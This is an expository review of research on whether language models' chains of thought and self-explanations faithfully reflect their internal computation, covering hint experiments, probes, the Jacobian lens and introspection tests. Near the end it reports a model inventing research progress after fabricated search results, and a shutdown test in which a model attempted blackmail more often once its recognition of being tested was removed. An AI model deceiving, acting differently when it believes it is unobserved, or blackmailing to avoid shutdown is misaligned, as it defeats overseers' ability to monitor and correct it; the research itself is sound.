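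Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models pairs of questions, each pair being two versions of the same question, and asked each version ten times. They flagged a pair if a model got one version right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, and if the error matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. They flagged 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote extended reasoning first, the figure fell to 0.04%, or two pairs. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, was 0.37%.

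The researchers think the phrasing of a question makes the models lean toward yes or no, and that the models then produce an argument to fit. They concede that reversing the question could instead change which facts a model recalls, and that the model could then reach its answer by actually reasoning from those facts. This would explain why a model sometimes gives different release dates for the same film. It explains the river example less well, because the model placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina both times and changed only the standard of comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

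The low rates for models that reason at length are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of omission. A model that consistently gave the right answer to both questions would pass no matter what its reasoning left out. The researchers also found unfaithful reasoning on hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step that they presented as a proof. When asked about the step separately, the models classified it as illogical.

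### Incomplete or unfaithful

Many researchers treat the chain of thought as a way to see how a model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated them this way, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. It argues that the hint experiments and similar evidence do not justify doing so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's calculation involves huge numbers of activations, and a few sentences cannot describe all of it. An account can leave something out without being false, as with the student who said that his mother used Tide.

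They repeated the hint experiment on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Replacing these chains of thought with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the conditions, and 60% in one. So the models were often using the reasoning, even though it did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 attempts was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that explanations that omit the hint are selective rather than unfaithful.

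But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If each attempt mentions it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations (*p* = 0.13), the chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations (*k* = 16) mentions it is 0.89. A model could therefore score almost 90% while leaving the hint out of 87% of its explanations, and a user normally gets only one. For hints in attached data or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the score, so the models almost never mentioned those hints.

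*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online critique, describes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as showing that a question can influence the answer by a route other than the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava separated the routes with a statistical method called causal mediation analysis. Their strongest evidence is that part of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought even when the text does not mention the hint. The hint can lead the model to write an argument for the hinted answer, and the argument then leads it to choose that answer.

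In such a case, the argument is a real cause of the answer, but the explanation omits what made the model argue that way, much as a shopper might compare the stockings and overlook the effect of their order. The explanation may satisfy someone checking the answer's logic, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know why the model changed its answer, because the hint is the only thing that changed.

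### When a task needs written reasoning

The hints in most of these experiments are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" does not need to write anything down to choose C. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to use the hint.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty to accompany mathematics problems that the models being tested had failed to solve in ten attempts. One hint was an exchange of emails containing a riddle about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The solution is 11, and another email says to add four, which gives 15. The problems had numerical answers instead of multiple choices, so the answers were hard to guess, and a correct one meant that the model had used the hint.

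METR prevented each model from writing any reasoning and measured how much probability it gave to the answer a hint pointed to. The hint counted as trivial for that model if the probability was at least 99%, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. Three hints that METR took from Anthropic's earlier experiments were trivial for every model it tested.

METR examined 21,272 responses in cases where the models needed written reasoning, and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the hint. A separate language model, used to judge from the reasoning whether a response had used a hint, detected 99.3% of the responses that had and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. When the hints were trivial, the reasoning often did not mention them, but the separate model still detected about 99% of the responses that had used them.

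The count of three relies on a generous definition of faithfulness. Reasoning could count as faithful if it showed the main steps of the calculation, even if it gave a false account of where they came from. In an example METR invented, a model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply two numbers, then does the calculation in the hint. This would count as faithful because a reader could see what the model was doing. When METR required the reasoning to mention the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult hints.

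Detection may also have been unusually easy. The models could not solve the problems, so a correct answer with no proper solution behind it was a strong clue. METR also used a special prompt to make the models use the hints, which they otherwise often ignored. Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when hint use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses used a hint, a detector with METR's error rates would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the others, so only about one in five flagged responses would have used a hint.

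METR's results therefore support using written reasoning to notice what a model is doing, at least on tasks that require such reasoning, but they give less support to trusting a model's explanations of why it does it.

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue in a position paper for checking a model's chain of thought for signs that it is about to do something harmful. They give two reasons why such signs might appear there. The model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and it may tend to reason in the text even on easier tasks that don't require it. They consider the second reason less dependable, and they do not know whether the most serious harms would always require difficult reasoning. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

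Korbak and colleagues also warn that readable reasoning may not last. Models learn to write like people by training on human text, but further training that rewards only correct answers could make their reasoning drift from ordinary language. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could make the text reflect less accurately how the model reaches its answers. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how informative their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive way to track two aspects of informativeness: how easy the text is to read and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes.

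Developers' own tests now give some grounds for the warning. OpenAI's 2026 safety report for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo, found a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well the model's reasoning supports monitoring. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat part of its calculation before it writes the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further and produce models whose reasoning nobody can read.

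## Information inside a language model that it does not report

When a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, that influence must have passed through the model's activations. Researchers can record every activation and rerun the model as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. They need to work out what information the activations contain and whether the model uses it.

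### Probes and interventions

Researchers train a probe to read one particular kind of information from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of a passage. She runs the model on thousands of passages, records the activations at one layer, and labels each set "Spanish" or "not Spanish". The simplest kind of probe then learns a weight for each activation and adds them up:

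score = *w*₁ × *h*₁ + *w*₂ × *h*₂ + … + *b*

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The probe classifies a passage as Spanish if the score is above zero. If it usually classifies new passages correctly, the activations contain information about the language.

However, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information the model encodes but never uses. Skin responses in the gambling task raised the same problem, since they could accompany a choice without causing it.

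To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and check whether the output changes. They can remove a representation (called ablation), add one, or replace one with another. If replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changes the answer, the model was using that representation. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used it, or may have the same information elsewhere in another form. A large enough change can also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information, so researchers compare it with random changes of the same size.

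### How a model adds two numbers

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They broke the model's activations into simpler components and estimated how much each one contributed to the others and to the answer.

The model used two paths at the same time, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit. If the first path gives about 92, and the second finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, the answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

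When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

This is the closest parallel in a language model to a person who learned a skill one way and explains it another. Training rewarded the model for predicting the right total, however it calculated it. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation. Similarly, fielders learn to catch through practice and get their ideas about catching from elsewhere. The parallel with the split-brain patient is looser, because his explanation went wrong after surgery, whereas nobody had interfered with the model.

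The model's explanation also fails the observer control. Someone who had never seen the model's activations would guess that it carried the 1, so the model could have given this explanation without access to its own calculation.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case with choice blindness, but add that such dissociations are not yet well documented in language models. The question is also ambiguous, because a user who asks how a model got 95 may want a method they can check, and carrying is a correct one. A person who had added by rounding might give the same reply if they thought the questioner wanted to learn how to add. The result also applies only when the model adds without writing out its steps, since a model that writes out the carrying before it answers may depend on it.

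### Facts that a model encodes but does not output

In the 2025 paper *Inside-Out*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested whether language models encode more facts than they express. They had three open-weight models answer factual questions without looking anything up, collected many possible answers to each question, and determined which were correct.

They then scored the answers in two ways. External scores used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer or its response when asked whether the answer was true. The internal score came from a probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's activations. For either kind of score, they measured knowledge of a question as

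knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, worded differently, and five incorrect ones, which makes ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the model's output ranks the correct answer higher in five pairs, the model's external knowledge is 0.5. If the probe ranks the correct answer higher in seven, the model's internal knowledge is 0.7, which is 40% higher. Gekhman and colleagues found an average relative gap of 40% across the three models.

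For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the model had a 0.3% chance of producing the answer on each attempt, it would fail all 1,000 attempts only about 5% of the time.

The comparison may favour the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of correct and incorrect answers. The probability a model gives to an answer also depends on the answer's length and wording, so a low probability can result from awkward phrasing rather than a lack of knowledge. Asking the model whether the answer is true avoids that problem, but, as with people, a better question might have elicited more information.

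Another explanation for the 1,000 failed attempts is that the model had to produce the answer, while the probe only had to recognise one it was given. Producing an answer is harder for people too. This does not explain the 40% gap, because the external scores also came from ranking supplied answers.

Even if the gap is real, it differs from the dissociations in which people act on knowledge they cannot report. The model does not visibly act on the fact or report it, and only the probe reveals it.

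### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, then tested what else those representations do. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens works like this:

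word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the set of activations to be read, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next word or piece of a word. The highest-scoring words are the ones that these activations, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Almost anything might lead to a given word in a single text, so the lens uses averaging to pick out representations that lead to the word across many texts.

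For example, a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens's output at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this, replacing that step made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that matched the new step 70% of the time. Replacing the step also worked at earlier layers than replacing the answer did, so the representation of "spider" probably did not just contain a trace of the answer, "8".

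The lens selects representations for their effect on words, which guaranteed some connection to what the model reports but not the role they turned out to play in silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. They recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a concept, then split this pattern into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the pattern.

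They then told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and replaced one part of the pattern with the corresponding part for another sport. Replacing the readable part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the remainder did so only 5% of the time, though they made the two changes equally large. A probe could therefore find a lot of information about a concept even if that information has little effect on what the model says.

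The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and some of its output makes no sense to a reader. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in questions about it. The answer changed to match in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly.

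### What a model does without them

A model can use information without going through these readable representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the readable representation of each passage's language with that of another language. When they changed Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

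The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. A researcher who read only the activations would have concluded that the model was using this representation every time.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written to know where to break each line. It did this well, but numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens until someone asked about the count. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break.

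When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. The model could also use the count in an unfamiliar task. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and the replacement changed this to "S".

The line count resembles implicit knowledge in people because it guides what the model does without being in the form the model reports from. The lens did not detect numbers at first, which is a null result, but a fairly good one because the lens did detect them when the question changed. Unlike the fielders, the model could report the information when asked.

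The question seems to have made the count reportable, just as questions during a task may make people aware of something they had not noticed. A model's correct answer about its line length shows that the model had the information, but not that the information was reportable while the model was writing.

To see what else depends on the readable representations, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each point in the text, over a range of layers. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice factual questions. It did much worse at translation, summarization and questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

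### Unreported information that affects behaviour

The lens can also reveal judgments that a model does not state. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down a research team. It ignored them in its reply and made up research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The last probably refers to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or false information in material the model reads. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognised the trick. That is plausible, but the lens shows only that the model recognised the trick, not why it left the results out.

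The researchers had better evidence from another test, in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the representations of these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Its recognition of the test had therefore influenced its behaviour. The same recognition may also have influenced the model in the 29% of original runs where its reasoning did not mention a test, but these figures cannot show whether it did. The lens also does not detect every influence of this kind. The researchers warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using the readable representations, just as it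 breaks lines without them.

Where a model stores information may affect whether the model can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. Partway through training, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of the preferences matched its choices only weakly (0.25). With more training, the correlation between its descriptions and its choices rose to 0.83, though the researchers never trained the model to describe preferences.

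Atkinson and colleagues then removed what the model had learned, layer by layer, and found that the more accurate version had stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. In a smaller model, restricting training to roughly the first quarter to half of the layers also made descriptions more accurate. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it is available early enough. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a model can act on something it describes badly.

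### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable representations to the "global workspace" in Bernard Baars's 1980s theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and mostly outside consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that has limited capacity and that all these systems can read.

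The readable representations have some of these features. Only about 25 are active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time. The next layer amplifies these representations up to ten times as strongly as random patterns, which suggests that many parts of the model can use them.

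Entry into the workspace should also be sudden. The researchers tested this by giving the model a blend of two country names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, they settled sharply on one country or the other.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark but think that all-or-nothing entry into the workspace has yet to be fully demonstrated. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer can loop only by writing text and reading it back.

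Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims in another invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The weakest is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with flexibly. A stronger one is that these representations form a single system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what happens next. The strongest is that this system also connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes.

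They find the evidence strong for the weakest claim and inconclusive for the second. The lens selects everything that makes a word more likely, so the representations it finds might have little else in common. The model could use some of them for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of distinct modules.

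None of the three claims settles whether a model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside a language model, but remain highly uncertain about experience. The weakest claim is what matters for judging a model's explanations, because it means that only some of the information a model uses is in a form it can report. The model may still report that information inaccurately.

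A company ran the main experiments on its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the invited commentaries, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### A test of implicit memory in models

A model that tracks line length without mentioning it may seem to have something like human implicit memory. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, tried to measure implicit memory in models with 300 short exercises. In each one, the model encounters some material, deals with unrelated or misleading text, and then, without a reminder, faces a situation in which the earlier material should affect its first response.

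There are three kinds of exercise, with 100 of each. In the first, the model learns an unusual procedure, such as giving a command's destination before its source, and has to keep using it. In the second, it learns something from repeated failures, such as that a certain tool is unreliable. In the third, it reads a vivid passage, for example about an Arctic expedition, and later has to invent a name or slogan. Another language model then compares this with a version written after a neutral passage.

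The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall, while five doctoral students in computer science all scored 100%. Models were much better at learning to prefer something (75.0%) than at learning to hold back a usual response (17.6%). Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score for procedures, at 76.7%, but scored only 41.7% for learning from failures. A model's score on one kind of implicit memory task is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

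The overall score makes the gap between models and people look clearer than it is. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73% on the first two kinds of exercise, but its score of about 50 on the Arctic-style exercises lowered its overall score. The Arctic-style score measures how strongly the earlier passage influenced the model's writing, so it is odd to treat a low one as a failure. The scale's highest band also ends at 95, so the students' 100% is hard to interpret. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

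The exercises also do not test whether the knowledge is implicit in the sense used for people. The procedure exercises give the model the rule outright, and the model can still consult the earlier text in the conversation. Qin and colleagues score what the model does without checking whether it could also state what it had learned, so a high score would not have shown implicit memory. The low scores show that models often fail to apply recent experience without a reminder. Neither high nor low scores support assuming that information a model does not report works like a person's implicit memory.

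## Whether language models can describe what drives their choices

In the artificial grammar task, people sort strings of letters and then try to state the rule behind them. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave language models a similar task in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* A model read strings of five words, each labelled "true" or "false" by a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". It had to label a new string and, in a separate test, state the rule.

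### Following a rule and stating it

A model that labels strings correctly may be using a slightly different rule from the intended one, just as people may learn only fragments of a grammar. Sherburn and colleagues checked for this by altering the strings. If the rule required the word "receive", for example, they misspelled it as "recieve", and a model that still answered "true" was following a looser rule.

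On the three rules that each model followed best, GPT-4 labelled 93% of the altered strings correctly, and GPT-3, an older model, labelled 90%. But GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, and GPT-3 only 7%. When the models had to pick the right rule from two, GPT-4 was always right and GPT-3 did no better than chance.

GPT-3 therefore seemed to follow rules that it could neither state nor recognise. But it was a poor subject for the test, because OpenAI had trained it to continue text rather than to follow instructions. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, until it followed ten of the rules reliably. It still did not state any of them correctly in 200 attempts. Next they fine-tuned it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, rotating which rule they left out. It scored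 zero on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one. Like people, GPT-3 showed knowledge on a recognition test that it had not shown when describing the rules in its own words. When it had to choose between two rules, it beat chance for about half of them before any training on that task and for nine of them afterwards.

GPT-4's success is weak evidence of introspection. It had access to the labelled strings when it stated the rule, so it could have inferred the rule from them, as any outsider could. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their test cannot distinguish such an inference from a report of how the model labelled the strings. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), which also compares models with Reber's participants, adds that a model may match people's accuracy at learning rules by using approximate shortcuts rather than the rules.

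### Reporting preferences learned in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, with no descriptions of those choices. They then asked the models about their habits in a new conversation that did not include the examples, so the models could not work out a rule from them there. Lindsey recounts that when asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, a model answered "risk-seeking".

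Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the fine-tuning may have taught the model both to take risks and to call itself a risk-taker. If the model came to represent the assistant it plays as someone who likes risk, that would produce both the risky choices and the description without the model having to examine how it chooses. Lindsey sees signs of introspection in a follow-up by Atticus Wang and colleagues, who found that a model could still describe the habit when the training could only add one fixed pattern to its activations. But a common cause would explain that result just as well, since a single pattern was enough to produce both the habit and the description.

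Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detailed reports. They adapted the method used to compare people's choices of homes with the weights people said they gave each attribute. They invented 100 situations in which a character always makes the same kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, using examples that never mentioned the weights.

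The weights are random, and across 100 characters negative weights are as common as positive ones, so a model cannot use common sense to report them correctly. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of −80 for floor area and 30 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these features. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for area and 0.5 for ceilings, and condo B scores 0.2 and 0.4. Condo A is then worth −57 and condo B −4, so Macbeth picks condo B, the smaller one. A model that guessed he wanted more space, as most buyers do, would wrongly report a positive weight for floor area.

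After fine-tuning, each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the models considered a choice and reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without giving a decision. They could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

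| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports from the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

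The original models' reports barely matched the weights that the fine-tuned models used, so the fine-tuned models' reports did not simply draw on common sense from before fine-tuning. But these reports were still far from complete: a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they would often mislead a reader about a particular attribute.

After Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters, the models' reports on the other half improved. The models could not have improved by guessing better what people want, because the weights for the other half were random too. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to use the scale, for instance by giving large negative numbers more readily.

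The last two rows of the table concern 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, had to rely on its own idea of what he would like. Training on reports about the original characters made reports about the new ones more accurate, so the benefit extended beyond preferences learned in fine-tuning. But unlike the instilled preferences, these were not random, so common sense could also produce accurate reports. A model that has learned to report what a sensible person would want may score well here, because it probably chooses that way too.

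Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the correlation of about 0.80 found in people choosing homes. The figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure is an average of each person's own correlation, while the models' figures pool the attributes of all the characters. Also, unlike the models, the people had not been trained on correct answers.

A model can also learn to choose according to such preferences but report them badly. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on five open-weight Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the random preferences. Two of the smaller models tended to report the opposite of what they chose, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In 15 training runs on models from another family, Gemma-4, some of the models that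 chose well described their preferences accurately and the rest did so poorly.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. As with risk-taking, fine-tuning on choices may have incidentally taught the models to state the matching weights.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied a kind of observer control to language models, with a second model as the outsider.

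Researchers asked a model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as whether it would be an even number or what its second letter would be. They asked about a property because a model could respond to "What would you say?" by just answering the prompt. The model had to make its prediction without writing any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared the prediction with its actual answer.

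Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Fine-tuning them on about 30,000 examples of their own behaviour helped, with GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rising from 33% to 49%.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more fine-tuning, its predictions changed to match, even though the new training included no questions about its behaviour. They concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

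This worked only for simple questions. Models could not predict properties of long answers, such as stories, and the training did not carry over to other tasks that require self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. A correct prediction also does not show that a model knows why it would give that answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may silently compute its answer and then read off the property. Plunkett and colleagues regard this as a very limited kind of introspection, because it concerns what the model will say, not why. Lindsey describes a test by Laine and colleagues that comes closer to asking about causes. In it, models say which of two decision rules they would use in situations that fit both equally well. All the models they tested did only slightly better than chance.

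In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues offered a different explanation for the self-prediction advantage. They tested models' judgments about language and found that a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so it should predict itself best even if it uses the same method to predict itself and others. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce.

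Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did not rerun Binder and colleagues' experiment, and they note in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that some of the models they tested were fairly small. But similarity between models could explain both of Binder and colleagues' main results. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways that fine-tuning on Llama's answers would not remove. And a model whose behaviour has changed is more like its current self than its earlier version, so its predictions should follow the change. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, and thinks this is because a model has access to the abstractions it has learned. He does not think this shows that the model is aware of how it processes anything.

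According to Atkinson and colleagues, Belinda Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a model needs significantly less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. This is encouraging for training models to explain themselves, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence that the model looks inward, because similarity may also explain this result, and an explainer that closely resembles its subject might learn quickly too.

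Song and colleagues also want a stricter definition of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan required only that an accurate report be causally connected to the state it describes. A model could meet that requirement by rereading its own output and drawing conclusions that any reader could draw. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation.

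### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

Lindsey changed a model's internal state and checked whether the model reported the change, a method he calls concept injection. This method doesn't require a comparison with other models. To find the pattern of activations for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then started a new conversation, told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer.

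An inserted pattern makes a model more likely to use the corresponding word. If Lindsey had just asked what the model was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about" and continued with "bread" only because that word had become more likely. He therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. He argues that to answer "yes" first, the model must in some way have registered that its state was unusual.

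The best models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, identified the inserted concept on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. When he inserted nothing, the publicly released versions of Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. Models without the further training that turns them into assistants also raised many, and they identified inserted concepts no more often than they raised false alarms.

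Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. One was that the insertion made the model say "yes" to everything, but it did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Another was that the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore changed the question so that the model could name any concept if it detected nothing. The model still reported an inserted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

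The result depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the insertion. Even when the model correctly identifies an inserted concept, other details in its answer may be invented. In one trial, Lindsey inserted a pattern associated with text in capital letters, and the model correctly linked it to loudness or shouting. The answer also described the thought as standing out unnaturally, but the experiment doesn't show whether that description matched anything inside the model.

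Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies, in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. He asked a model to say the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. If he also inserted the pattern for "bread" before that word, the model more often said it had meant it, and sometimes gave a reason why bread had come to mind. Inserting the pattern later, during the question, did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations. Its claim that it meant to say "bread" therefore depended on an internal state, although the reason it gave was confabulated.

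This may not mean that the model keeps track of its own intentions. Any system that predicts text benefits from noticing when a word does not fit, since writers often correct or explain their slips. The inserted pattern may have made "bread" look like a natural continuation, so the model had no reason to disown it. Lindsey thinks the most ordinary explanation of his results is several separate mechanisms, each suited to one narrow task. Detecting a thought worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, while the effect on disowned words was strongest at an earlier layer.

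### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald think language models detect inserted concepts much as a native speaker detects bad grammar, knowing that something is wrong but not what. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts.

Both models detected insertions more often than they identified the inserted concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an inserted thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for detection and 13% for identification. Neither model reported an inserted thought when there was none, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

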